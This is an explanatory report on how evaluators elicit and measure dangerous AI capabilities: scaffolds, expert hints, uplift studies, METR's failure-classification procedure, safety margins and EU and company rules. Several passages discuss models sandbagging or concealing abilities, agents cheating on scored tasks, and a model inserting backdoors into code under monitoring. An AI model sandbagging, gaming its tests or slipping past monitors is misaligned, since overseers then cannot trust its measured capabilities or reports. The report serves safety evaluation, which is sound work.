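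Researchers trained all of these models to conceal abilities, and trained concealment may be unusually easy to undo. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models* raises this concern about the weak-supervision study. Greenblatt and colleagues found some evidence for it in a small experiment, where models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked later. Le's team found that a steering direction taken from models told to underperform recovered almost nothing from models trained to do so. If two artificial kinds of concealment differ that much, success against either is weak evidence about a model that began to underperform on its own. Such a model might resist elicitation more cleverly, though Taylor and colleagues add that it might also be easier to catch if it had to reason openly about when to fail.

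Most of the underperformance described earlier in this report involved no concealment. OpenAI's model kept losing its earlier reasoning between moves on ARC-AGI-3, and no password or demonstration would have restored it. Greenblatt's team say that locked models test whether a method finds abilities that the right prompt could release. Results on locked models give little indication of what the same models could do with better tools.

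## Which gains belong in an estimate of danger

Whether an estimate of danger should include a higher score from better tools depends on the threat model, which describes who might use the model to cause harm, how, and with what skill and resources. ARC Prize kept specially prepared scaffolds off its official leaderboard because it wanted to measure general progress. But for someone trying to prevent one kind of attack, a scaffold that helps only with that attack may matter more than any general improvement.

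### Narrow gains on harmful tasks

CyberSecEval 2 tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the test's buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) report that a project called Naptime gave the same model a new scaffold. With it, the model exploited 71% in a single attempt, and all of them when it could try several times.

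Even if that scaffold helped with nothing else, the gain would belong in an estimate of the danger from hacking, because many attackers want to exploit flaws. It would be weak evidence of general progress in AI.

A gain on a test of a dangerous capability belongs in an estimate of danger only if the test resembles the real task closely enough. If all the flaws in a test were planted by the same recipe, a scaffold could raise the score by exploiting that recipe and still be useless on real software.

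The task also has to be one that holds attackers back. Suppose a plan has three steps that must all work, with independent chances of 90%, 80% and 5%. The plan succeeds 3.6% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.05). A scaffold that makes the first step certain raises this to 4%, while one that raises the last step to 50% brings it to 36%. Both scaffolds help with a single step, but only the second adds much danger.

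Finally, a likely user has to be able to get the scaffold. Few people could build one that took specialists a year, but anyone can download it once somebody publishes it. An evaluator who considers only what an amateur could build will miss the scaffolds an amateur could download.

### Hints from the evaluator's experts

Some gains are credited to the model but come from knowledge that the evaluator supplied. Suppose testers want to know whether a model could guide an untrained person through difficult laboratory work, and they use a harmless procedure as a substitute.

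| What the prompt contains | Share of attempts in which the model writes correct instructions |
|---|---|
| The bare request | 10% |
| Advice that untrained people gathered in a day of web searches | 20% |
| Advice from a biologist who has done the procedure for years | 60% |

The biologist tells the model which of several methods to choose and where that method usually goes wrong. If the worry is an untrained person working alone, only the 10-point gain from the web searches should count. If the worry is a group that includes such a biologist, the whole 50-point gain should count. But that group might have written correct instructions 55% of the time without any AI, in which case the model has added very little.

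One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns models that would let a well-funded team do chemical or biological weapons work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. If testers gave the model hints from one of those specialists, its success would not show that it could replace one.

Evaluators should still keep the result with expert hints. If a hint already appears in a textbook or a forum, beginners can use it too, provided they can recognise it as the right one. Another model may also be able to write the hint. The result may also be an early warning, because the model's successor may not need the hint. The AI Security Institute suggests using elicitation experiments as a cheap way to forecast future capabilities.

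### Measuring people and models together

Instead of guessing which hints a user could write, researchers can recruit people and let them write their own. In an uplift study, they measure how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend at least three conditions:

- people working without AI, but with web search and the other ordinary resources they would normally have
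- the model working alone
- people working with the model, through the same interface that real users would have

They define the uplift ratio as

U = performance of people with AI / performance of people alone.

A second ratio, S, divides the same performance by that of people alone or the model alone, whichever is better. If people succeed on 20% of tasks, the model on 30% and the two together on 50%, U is 2.5 and S is about 1.7. An S below 1 means that people and the model did worse together than the better of the two did alone. If the model was the better one, this result shouldn't reassure evaluators, because an attacker could let the model work alone.

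Vaccaro and colleagues list scaffolds among the conditions that a study should specify in advance and, where possible, vary. Researchers could give one group an ordinary chatbot and another group the same model in a ready-made scaffold. The difference between the groups would show how much the scaffold helps users like the participants, as long as the scaffold contains no advice that such users couldn't get. As in the brain-training trials, researchers must assign people to groups at random, because someone who has already done a task can't attempt it again as a beginner.

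The uplift ratio (U) can mislead when people seldom succeed without AI. A rise from 1% to 5% gives a U of 5, while a rise from 40% to 80% gives only 2, although the second adds ten times as many successes. If nobody succeeds without AI and somebody succeeds with it, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign of a new capability that needs the closest scrutiny. In a small study, an infinite U may be a fluke, because even if none of 20 unaided people succeed, the true success rate could be as high as 14%. Evaluators therefore need to see the success rates as well as the ratio.

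Small samples can also hide a real danger. Vaccaro and colleagues criticise studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for recruiting too few people, leaving out control conditions and scoring inconsistently. They want studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. If a study finds no significant difference, they want a further test of whether any effect lies within limits the researchers set beforehand.

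Uplift studies can take months, and models change faster than that. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using results from older models to work out how scores on cheap automated benchmarks relate to uplift, then predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores. This would save a lot of time, but if a developer has tuned a scaffold to one of those benchmarks, the predicted uplift will rise even if the model has become no more useful to anyone. Participants in uplift studies are also imperfect stand-ins for attackers, who may work for months and learn from each other.

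### Bounding a person and bounding a model

An uplift study assumes that the danger comes from a person, but the model may also do harm that nobody asked for. *When does capability elicitation bound risk*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, therefore separates two purposes of elicitation.

Human-bounding elicitation sets an upper limit on what a person could achieve with the model, for example by building a scaffold or fine-tuning it. Generalization-bounding elicitation sets an upper limit on what the model might do if real use brings out behaviour that the test did not. In both cases, the developer replaces an unknown person or model with a "bounding adversary" that is at least as dangerous. A team of testers stands in for the person, and the stand-in for the model may be a version that the developer has trained to do its best at the harmful task.

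The essay gives the example of a developer worried that a model will insert backdoors (hidden means of access) into the company's code. Researchers give the model programming tasks under the monitoring it would face in real use, and prompt it with promising attack strategies. They use the results to estimate how many backdoors it might insert over a whole deployment.

Expert hints are appropriate in this test, where the threat is the model itself, because they stand in for strategies that the model might think of without help or find in the company's documents. The test may overrate a model that would never have thought of them, but the developer can't easily tell which models those are. The same hints don't belong in an estimate of what an unskilled user could do, because they would inflate it.

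Generalization-bounding elicitation is the harder of the two. A model may underperform because it is sandbagging, is averse to harmful tasks, or imitates what a person would write instead of working out the best approach. Developers can train a "helpful-only" version that doesn't refuse harmful requests. According to the essay, this training should remove a general aversion to harm, because the aversion would appear throughout the training tasks, but it may not remove sandbagging confined to a few important tasks.

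Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks and randomly chooses five for training and five for testing. One of the test tasks is collusion with other AI models. If the model sandbags only on collusion, training never penalises the sandbagging, and the low test score understates the model's ability. Random selection normally makes training and test tasks comparable, but it can't guarantee that with only ten tasks.

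Training a model to copy people can also limit its performance. In RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, agents check their score about eight times as often as human experts. A scaffold that forces an agent to work like a human expert could therefore hide part of its ability.

### Lower bounds and upper bounds

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capabilities but not upper bounds. A model that fails a task might still succeed with a better scaffold or more training, and nobody has a principled way to tell when elicitation is as good as it can be. GPT-4 Turbo's 5%, for example, understated what it could do with the new scaffold. A model might also learn a missing skill from material in its prompt while it works.

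The argument has merit, but a dangerous-capability evaluation often doesn't need an absolute upper bound. To assess misuse, evaluators need to know only what likely attackers could get from the model. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators can in principle find this out if they are better than the attackers at finding dangerous uses. According to the Redwood essay, comparing the two sides is fairly straightforward when the model and its surroundings stay fixed, because only their labour and skill need to be compared.

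The disagreement is therefore mostly about practice. Barnett and Thiergart think it extremely likely that current evaluations miss important routes to harm or elicit too little of a model's capability. They also note that evaluators may rely on advantages over attackers, such as fine-tuning or access to models without safety training, and that these advantages disappear if an attacker steals the weights. They doubt that evaluators can compare their own abilities with those of states, because the relevant information about states is classified. They add that a state might find it easier to pursue its aims directly than to elicit capabilities from AI, unless the model offers something new or makes large-scale attacks much cheaper.

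Their case is strongest for a model acting on its own, because it might use abilities that no human tester had discovered. Fine-tuning can help reveal such abilities where people can supply training examples, but nobody can supply examples of an attack that no human has thought of. The Redwood essay describes conditions under which elicitation would still work, and calls its effectiveness a messy empirical question.

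A success with a biologist's hints is a lower bound on what the model can do with those hints, but not on what an untrained person could do with the model. Barnett and Thiergart similarly point out that a model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably answer about 60% of similar questions from that set, but real attacks don't come from a standard set.

Developers have to make decisions without settling this argument. In August 2026 OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in its upcoming model Astra. An Anthropic (2026) policy update concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the company's threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and more subjective.

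Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats a model that reaches none of its capability levels as an acceptable risk, on the grounds that it "should not possess the capabilities required". This is a claim about the upper limit of what the model can do, so it is only as reliable as the elicitation used to test the model.

### What different attackers could use

The AI Security Institute points out that attackers need knowledge of the field to judge a model's answers as well as to write prompts. For example, a scaffold may raise a score by producing twenty answers and keeping the best, but only someone who can tell which answer is best can get that gain.

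The table gives a rough idea of which gains each kind of attacker could reach when the developer keeps the weights private.

| Attacker | Gains within reach | Gains probably out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| One person with a basic technical education and a small budget | Commercial agents, published scaffolds and prompts, and inference budgets of tens or hundreds of dollars | Gains from hints that take rare expertise to write or check, and from fine-tuning that the developer doesn't offer |
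| A skilled team with about a million euros and several months | The same, plus custom scaffolds, playbooks for one target, automatic prompt search and advice from the team's own experts | Gains from changing the weights, unless the team steals them |
| A state programme | The same, plus very large inference budgets, rare specialists and possibly stolen weights | Few that an evaluator can safely rule out |

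The scale in the middle row comes from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025). The Code describes non-state attackers as comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and up to €1 million for one operation. It uses this description to set standards for protecting model weights, not for elicitation, but such a team could clearly also build a good scaffold.

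Company thresholds describe attackers less exactly. Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. Its threshold for new weapons concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. Google DeepMind's level for weapons of mass destruction refers to "low to medium resourced actors". A developer could reasonably count gains from a custom playbook when testing against Anthropic's new-weapons threshold, but leave them out for the known-weapons threshold unless the playbook has been published.

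The relevant user for automating AI research is the developer. Google DeepMind doesn't expect other groups to put much more effort into this automation than it does, so it may use its own research progress as evidence. It expects any acceleration to come from systems of models built into workflows rather than from a model alone. Its private scaffolds should therefore count in full, even if they work only on its own code and nobody outside the company could copy them.

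### Open weights and later scaffolds

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune the model and remove its safeguards. Barnett and Thiergart note that attackers are then in essentially the same position as evaluators. For an open model, the first row of the table has to include fine-tuning, or at least the fine-tuned versions that more skilled people share.

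Publishing the weights also lengthens the period that an estimate has to cover. The Redwood essay recommends that developers of closed models treat a changing world as a series of short, stable periods, and repeat their evaluations as scaffolds and fine-tuning methods improve. If a new scaffold makes an old model dangerous, the developer can strengthen its safeguards or withdraw it. OpenAI could have done so when the Naptime result appeared, because it controlled the servers that ran GPT-4 Turbo. Nobody can withdraw a model that people have downloaded, so the estimate made before release has to allow for scaffolds that don't exist yet.

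According to the essay, testers who can't match the whole open-source community can still read what it publishes, so they may stay ahead of a lone attacker who reads the same papers. This works only while they keep testing. If the model is open, they can warn about dangers they find later, but they can't undo the release.

Counting every future scaffold as added danger would be too pessimistic, because by the time a scaffold appears, an attacker may have better models to choose from. Google DeepMind takes this into account by considering the extra risk from its own release low if other public models have similar abilities and few safeguards. That is reasonable for one company's decision, but if every company reasons this way, all of them can release models that together make attacks much easier.

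### What current rules require

The EU Code has the most detailed requirements on elicitation. Signatories must use state-of-the-art methods to minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model. Its examples include prompting, fine-tuning, and adjusting scaffolds, tools and inference budgets. At a minimum, elicitation must match that of likely attackers and fit the model's expected use. Expected use covers the scaffolds and tools in planned products and those that people already use with similar models.

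The European Commission's text also states that evaluators should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, as well as engineers to fix software bugs or refusals that artificially lower scores. It describes at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. In most cases, it also requires outside evaluators to test the model.

*Frontier AI safety regulations*, a METR guide for laboratory staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026), lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the Code's signatories. Companies that haven't signed, such as Meta, have to show by other means that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The guide gives August 2026 as the start of enforcement. The Future of Life Institute compared the Code with the practice of eight developers. It found that some practices include flexible token limits in hacking tests and counting success in any of five attempts.

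California's SB 53 instead requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and Kodama and Chen explain that a company can be liable for up to $1 million each time it breaks its own framework. The law's requirements on elicitation therefore depend largely on what each company has promised. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a document for SB 53, separate from their better-known and broader safety policies. OpenAI's document (2026) also covers the EU Code.

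Those policies differ a good deal on elicitation:

- **Google DeepMind**, in version 3.1 of its framework from April 2026, aims to apply scaffolds and inference budgets suited to each risk scenario, in order to assess the systems that people will probably build with the model. It acknowledges that others may put far more effort into elicitation than its own evaluators do, and calls for conservative evaluations as a result.
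- **OpenAI** introduced research categories in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, for risks where it is still developing threat models and elicitation techniques. The framework treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound, according to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. It combines cheap automated tests with less frequent, more rigorous studies. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also notes that it gives no details of the capability evaluations.
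- **Anthropic** has no specific rule on elicitation in the main text of version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026. It promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk and to publish its reasoning. The policy's history shows how the requirement changed. The 2023 version included a rule about using 1% of compute for elicitation. In 2024 Anthropic replaced it with a general requirement to match the efforts of likely adversaries, and in February 2026 it rewrote the whole policy.

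Anthropic said it dropped fixed numbers in 2024 because new research can make specific methods obsolete. That is a fair point, but without a stated standard, readers have to judge the elicitation afresh in each risk report. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* had earlier found that seven of at least twelve company policies covered elicitation, including Anthropic's.

### Where the rules leave test-specific gains

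These documents are much clearer about too little elicitation than about too much fitting to the test. The EU Code comes closest to dealing with both. It requires external validity, meaning that results are a suitable proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test, and suggests documenting how varied the test is and how it differs from reality. It also gives keeping test data out of training as an example of good practice. But a developer could argue that this safeguard doesn't apply to a playbook that engineers wrote after reading the test tasks, because the playbook involves no training.

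Matching an attacker's elicitation abilities is ambiguous too. It could mean using the same techniques and budget, or also limiting the evaluator to the attacker's knowledge. Under the first reading, a biologist could write the prompts for a test of what beginners can do, as long as beginners know how to write prompts. The second reading would exclude any hints the biologist put in those prompts. The Code sets a minimum for elicitation but no maximum, so it permits the hints under either reading.

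Suppose a playbook raises an agent's score on one hacking test from 40% to 70% but makes no difference on others, and the developer's threshold is 60%. Under the Code, the developer could count the higher score, since a skilled team could write the same playbook. It could also argue that the higher score is a poor proxy for real attacks and use the lower one. The published policies of Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't settle which score to use either, so two careful developers with identical results could reach opposite conclusions about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

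## How evaluators can decide which gains to count

Two developers are less likely to draw opposite conclusions from the same results if they decide beforehand which failures they will correct. In March 2024, METR published guidelines for doing this. The guidelines are meant to produce a score that reflects what a model could do after a moderate amount of further elicitation, without the evaluator having to do all of that work.

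### METR's procedure

The evaluator starts with basic elicitation, which means fine-tuning the model to follow instructions and use tools, if its developer hasn't already done so, and giving it the best available scaffold. At a minimum, the model must be able to reason before it acts, run commands and read their output, and keep working when a task's history no longer fits in its prompt. If there are several versions of the model or scaffold, the evaluator uses the one that performs best.

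The evaluator then runs the agent on the development set, reads the failed runs and sorts the causes into three kinds.

| Kind of failure | How to recognise it | Examples | In the final measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | It has nothing to do with underlying ability, and a small fix removes it on nearly all tasks | The model refuses on ethical grounds, waits for approval from a user who isn't there, or submits an unchecked answer with most of its budget left | Correct it |
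| Real | There is no obvious fix, and it is unclear whether the model could easily learn the skill | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept or loses sight of its goal | Leave it as a failure |
| Trade-off | A fix for one task is easy, but it may cause trouble on others | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, or its browser can't read one unusual website | Either correct it wherever it occurs, or improve it on the development set and leave what remains |

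This work continues until the evaluator has dealt with every major cause of failure, or has dealt with the five biggest and finds that new kinds keep appearing. The agent then attempts the held-out set, and the evaluator reads every failed run. If the cause of a failure is spurious, or is a trade-off the evaluator had already decided to correct, the evaluator can fix the problem and rerun the task, correct the mistake and let the agent continue from there, or count the run as a success. An outside reviewer can check that each remaining failure has a written explanation and a permitted reason for still counting as a failure, such as an unsuccessful attempt to fix it during development.

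METR also lists warning signs. Success rates should be close to 100% on the easiest tasks and fall towards zero on the hardest, so poor results on easy tasks suggest unfinished elicitation, and successes on very hard ones suggest lucky guesses. Scores that vary widely across runs of the same task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, suggest a fault in the task or the agent. If excluding or repeating runs significantly lowers the total score, METR treats that as evidence of gaming. This rule helps guard against a developer who wants a low score, but it does little to restrain an evaluator who wants a high one.

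Finally, the evaluators write a report that explains the failures and warning signs. They declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. They don't have to rule out that someone would find a way by trying a hundred strategies. METR suggests checking the declaration afterwards by having another team try to beat the score.

### A spurious failure is a prediction about transfer

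Calling a failure spurious amounts to predicting that its fix will work on other tasks. If a model fails because it doesn't know today's date or how its tools work, adding one paragraph to every prompt will solve the problem, so METR counts the failure as spurious. If it fails because it lacks a hint about one particular server, no single paragraph would help on all tasks, so METR counts the failure as real. A playbook of hints for individual tasks therefore corrects real failures, and METR's guidelines don't allow that in the final measurement.

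A fix can transfer without raising every score. Removing refusals, for instance, makes no difference on tasks the model never refused. The fix has to remove the failure wherever it occurs and do no harm elsewhere. Evaluators can test both by applying it to several unrelated suites.

Such a test is safer than relying on a description of the failure. METR's list of trade-offs includes scaffolds that lose important information by leaving out earlier parts of a run. GPT-5.6 Sol lost information this way on ARC-AGI-3 until OpenAI changed two memory settings. An evaluator who didn't know about those settings could have followed the guidelines faithfully and left most of the failures uncorrected.

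METR's procedure also conflicts with the rule against tuning on held-out tasks, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science endorses. Evaluators who read failed held-out runs and repair them have begun tuning on those tasks. The repair is defensible if it would have worked equally well on tasks nobody had read, so evaluators should demonstrate this on fresh tasks and publish the scores from before and after the repair.

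### What METR does now

As of 2024, METR had not run a full evaluation with this method or confirmed that the three kinds of failure were distinct in practice. It described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

METR's November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also uses the idea of a spurious failure, but it gives a main estimate and recalculates it under other assumptions rather than correcting failures to reach a single score. The table shows the model's time horizon, which here means the length of task it completes half the time.

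| Treatment of doubtful runs | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Main estimate: all tasks included, cheating counted as failure | 2 h 42 min |
| Seven faulty tasks removed | 3 h 28 min |
| Cheating counted as success | about 3 h 50 min |
| Both changes | about 5 h 15 min |

The seven tasks had ambiguous instructions or assumed tools that the agent lacked. METR warns that removing these tasks biases the result upwards, because it looked for faults only in failed runs. Removing them lengthened the horizons of both GPT-5 and the newer model by about 28%, so the comparison between the two hardly changed. METR reached the same judgement about risk from all four figures, which is a better reason for confidence than a precise main estimate would be.

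METR also tried other scaffolds, and found that OpenAI's own Codex scaffold did worse than METR's usual one. METR asked OpenAI to confirm that it had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. OpenAI confirmed that it had, but METR did not verify this.

Recalculated results don't always agree. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, it got three estimates, depending on how it counted cheating, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. Counting cheating as success gave an estimate of more than 270 hours, and METR considered none of the three robust. In such cases, evaluators should publish the range and not base decisions on the middle of it.

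### The AI Security Institute's checklist

METR's guidelines mostly address individual failures, while the checklist that the UK's AI Security Institute introduced in July 2025 treats each attempt at elicitation as an experiment. Researchers establish a baseline, choose the type of analysis and run a pilot study. They also guard against data leakage, in which information from the test tasks reaches the people or models doing the tuning. The checklist also covers fixing obvious failures, giving the model suitable tools and trying every prompting technique that might help. The Institute says that norms for the more intuitive parts of the work are still evolving.

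Its researchers also share negative results with each other, mainly to avoid repeating failed attempts. Outside readers need those results to judge whether a reported gain could be luck. Suppose scores vary by chance between runs, with a standard deviation of 4 points, and a team tries thirty prompts that make no difference. The best of the thirty will on average score about 8 points above the model's true level. Unless readers know about the other 29, they will take those 8 points for a gain instead of asking for that prompt to be run again.

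The International Network recommends dividing the tasks into three separate sets: two to five tasks for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final measurement. These percentages are a starting point, and having enough tasks in each set matters more than the exact split.

### Four scores on 60 tasks

Suppose an evaluator has 240 hacking tasks, uses 4 for exploration and 176 for tuning, and holds out 60. The model's score on those 60 rises in three steps.

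| Set-up | Tasks solved | Score | What the score can be used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scaffold | 18 | 30% | A baseline for measuring the effect of later changes |
| The same scaffold, after repairing the answer format | 27 | 45% | Comparing models, if all of them use the repaired scaffold |
| A scaffold tuned on other tasks | 33 | 55% | Estimating what users with a good scaffold could do on similar new tasks |
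| The tuned scaffold, with hints written for particular tasks | 45 | 75% | Estimating what attackers could do if they had equivalent hints for their real targets |

The evaluator should not use the 30% score to reassure anyone, because the model had already found nine more correct answers that the scorer rejected for their layout. Before relying on the 45% score, the evaluator should read those nine runs and check that the repair also recovers correct answers on the tuning tasks.

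For most misuse threat models, the 55% is the figure to compare with a safety threshold, because nobody had seen the 60 tasks while building the scaffold and a capable attacker could build something similar. With 60 tasks, the figure's 95% range is about 42% to 68%. A threshold of 60% would fall inside that range, and METR's rule for borderline results is to gather more data or treat the model as above the threshold.

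It is also uncertain whether the tuned scaffold is better than the repaired one, because it solved only six more tasks. If it solved six new tasks and lost none, a result that lopsided would arise by chance about 3% of the time. If it solved nine new tasks and lost three, the probability would be about 15%. Evaluators should therefore report which tasks changed as well as the totals.

The people who wrote the hints had read the 60 tasks, so the tasks are no longer held out for the 75% score. That score can't support a claim about the model's general hacking ability, but it would be wrong to discard it if attackers could study their targets in the same way. The evaluator could test whether the gain carries over by writing advice based on one group of targets and trying it on new targets of the same kind. If it does, the advice is useful for that kind of attack, and the gain should count for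 any attacker able to write or obtain the advice. The same test would settle much of the dispute over the playbook that raised a score from 40% to 70%.

### How a development score exposes overfitting

Now suppose that two teams start from the same scaffold, which scores 30% on both the tuning tasks and the held-out tasks.

| | Tuning tasks, before and after | Held-out tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|
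| Team A | 30% → 60% | 30% → 55% |
| Team B | 30% → 75% | 30% → 50% |

Team B scored higher on the tuning tasks, but its scaffold is worse. Both teams made the format repair, which is worth 15 points on either set. Beyond that, team B gained 30 points on the tuning tasks but only 5 on the held-out tasks, while team A gained 15 and 10. The 25-point gap between team B's two final scores is about three and a half times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be luck. The starting score was 30% on both sets, so the held-out tasks weren't harder. Without the starting scores, a reader couldn't tell whether the gap came from overfitting or from a difference in difficulty.

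METR treats a development score much higher than the held-out score as a warning sign, especially if the agent fails in different ways on the two sets. It suggests also testing an agent less closely fitted to the development tasks, to find out whether overfitting has lowered the held-out score. The evaluator should choose that agent in advance, because trying ten earlier versions on the held-out tasks and keeping the best would turn the held-out set into another development set.

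### Safety margins for later elicitation

Even a careful score reflects only what evaluators could get from the model by a certain date. METR's protocol therefore adds a margin for what a few more months of elicitation might gain. The 8 points that METR (2024) gained on held-out tasks by improving its own GPT-4 agents are a rough guide to the size of this margin. Adding 8 points raises the 55% in the example to 63%, which crosses a threshold of 60%. The margin should cover only improvements beyond the scaffold already tested, or evaluators will count the same gain twice.

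Points on one test don't translate into points on another, so researchers have looked for a common unit. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed the compute-equivalent gain:

compute-equivalent gain = training compute an unimproved model would need for the same score / training compute the improved model used

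Davidson and colleagues expressed the gain from a technique as the increase in training compute that would improve performance by the same amount. If a model with a new tool does as well as a model without it that had five times the training compute, the gain is 5. Most of the techniques they surveyed had gains above 5, and some exceeded 20. The fine-tuning that some techniques required typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. They recommended triggering protective measures before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. As an example, they cited Anthropic's 2023 practice of counting a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time.

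Small changes in the inputs can change the result of this calculation a lot. On HotpotQA, the set of questions used to test ReAct, a later scaffold called LATS scored 71 and ReAct scored 32. GPT-4 scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5, and Davidson and colleagues assumed it had ten times the training compute. If every 15 points takes ten times the compute, LATS's 39-point gain corresponds to 10^(39/15), or about 400 times the compute. Davidson and colleagues called this estimate very uncertain because it extends a line through only two data points. If GPT-4's lead had been 20 points instead of 15, the estimate would have been about 90 times.

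A more basic weakness is that the same technique can produce very different gains on different tasks. Davidson and colleagues estimated compute-equivalent gains on four tests for Minerva, a version of Google's PaLM with further training on mathematical and scientific texts.

| Test | Extra training alone | With the most common of many answers |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (harder) | 1,700 | 1,200,000 |
| OCWCourses (harder) | 67 | 2,400 |
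| GSM8K (easier) | 5 | 6 |
| MMLU-STEM (easier) | 5 | 12 |

They considered some of these figures implausibly high. A huge gain may only mean that extra training compute barely improves scores on that test. And where a bare model can't attempt a task at all, as with many agent tasks, the measure has no meaning. A developer that set a fivefold margin based on GSM8K would have been unprepared for the gain on MATH. This danger is greatest for test-specific gains, because a scaffold made for one kind of attack may have a small average gain but a very large one on that attack. Eli and Joel, who later tried to forecast compute-equivalent gains, acknowledged that their work involved a lot of guesswork.

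More recently, METR has estimated margins from the trend in time horizons. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it projected OpenAI's past rate of improvement six months ahead and chose a value near the top of the plausible range, 13 hours 25 minutes. It then used 20 hours as a cautious upper limit and asked whether a model at that level could cause the harms in question. This margin covers new models as well as new scaffolds, and METR warned that a breakthrough could invalidate it.

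Such margins go out of date quickly. In one of the trends that METR compared with this model's result, horizons double every four months, which would multiply them by about 2.8 in six months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Evaluators also cannot apply a margin from one field to another, because horizons on visual computer tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks (METR, 2026).

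Davidson and colleagues point out that a developer can justify a smaller margin if it keeps its weights private, monitors how people use the model, and can restrict dangerous uses.

### What a report should disclose

A reader who wants to judge a gain needs to know how the evaluator obtained it. The entries below continue the invented example.

| Item | Example entry | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
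| Scaffold | Version and code of both scaffolds, with the exact model version and provider | To repeat the test and look for task-specific instructions |
| Budget | 10 million tokens per attempt, one attempt per task, high reasoning effort | To judge whether a likely attacker could afford more |
| Tuning effort | Two engineers for three weeks, 30 versions tried, with scores for all of them | To allow for luck and judge how much improvement remains |
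| Tasks seen | 180 during development; hint writers read the other 60 after the 55% result | To know which scores are held-out results |
| Corrections | Nine rejected answers accepted after the format repair | To check whether the failures were spurious |
| More than one scaffold | 45% in the repaired original, 55% in the tuned one | To see how far the conclusion depends on the scaffold |

Zhang and colleagues accept two designs for comparing models. The evaluator can run every model in one fixed, published scaffold, or run every model in several scaffolds and report how often the ranking changes. A dangerous-capability evaluation usually needs results from several scaffolds, because attackers can choose their scaffold.

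The International Network asks evaluators to save full logs and to record the settings they discarded as well as those they kept. It also recommends naming the company that served the model, because providers may run the same model with different context lengths or at lower numerical precision. These recommendations aren't yet common practice. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 request for comments from the US standards agency, says consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge".

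Evaluators can't publish some details, because developers protect their trade secrets and hints for a real attack could help attackers. They can still report the number of hints, who wrote them and what kind of knowledge they contained. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers know how much they are taking on trust. METR had secured the right to disclose the redaction and to say whether its findings depended on the missing evidence.

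### Whether thorough elicitation costs too much

All this takes a lot of work. METR designed its 2024 protocol for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month, and still called the elicitation guidelines labour-intensive in its guide. If an agent attempts 60 tasks five times each and fails 45% of the time, somebody has to read 135 failed runs. At half an hour each, that takes nearly 70 hours for one model in one scaffold.

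Evaluators often have less time than they need. METR had about two weeks to evaluate GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Eight days in, OpenAI warned METR that a bug might have affected the model and said METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later.

One reply is that elicitation doesn't have to be exhaustive. METR's standard is whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the score, and its procedure allows evaluators to stop after the five biggest causes of failure. The easiest fixes often bring the largest gains. In the example, the format repair added 15 points and might take an afternoon. Evaluators can also reserve expensive work for models near a threshold. In 2024 METR thought a horizon under one hour made serious risk unlikely, even if a developer scaled the model up somewhat. Leading models have since far exceeded that horizon on software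 tasks, so evaluators can no longer save money on them this way.

Developers can save outside evaluators work by sharing the techniques they already use, which the evaluators would otherwise have to rediscover. Automated review can also reduce how much people have to read. METR had a model search 385 runs for cheating, and then needed to read only the 27 it flagged, of which 14 were real cases. The same method had caught 95% of a set of known examples. But an automated reviewer that is good at finding cheating may be poor at telling a spurious failure from a real one, so people still need to check a sample of its judgements.

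These savings don't solve the problem for small organisations. The International Network says it remains an open question what evaluators with limited resources should do first. The example suggests reading failed runs and repairing obvious faults first, then testing a second scaffold, and only then paying for extensive tuning. If the money runs out after the first step, the evaluator can report that the model solved 45% of the tasks with little elicitation, but not that 45% is the most an attacker would achieve.
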